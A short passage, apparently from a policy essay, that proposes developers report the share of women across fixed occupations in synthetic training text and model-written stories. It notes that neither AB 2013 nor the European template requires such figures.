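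Developers could publish more useful evidence without revealing their datasets. For a fixed set of occupations, they could report the share of women in the synthetic text and in the finished model's stories, then repeat the count for each new model. Neither AB 2013 nor the European template requires these figures.
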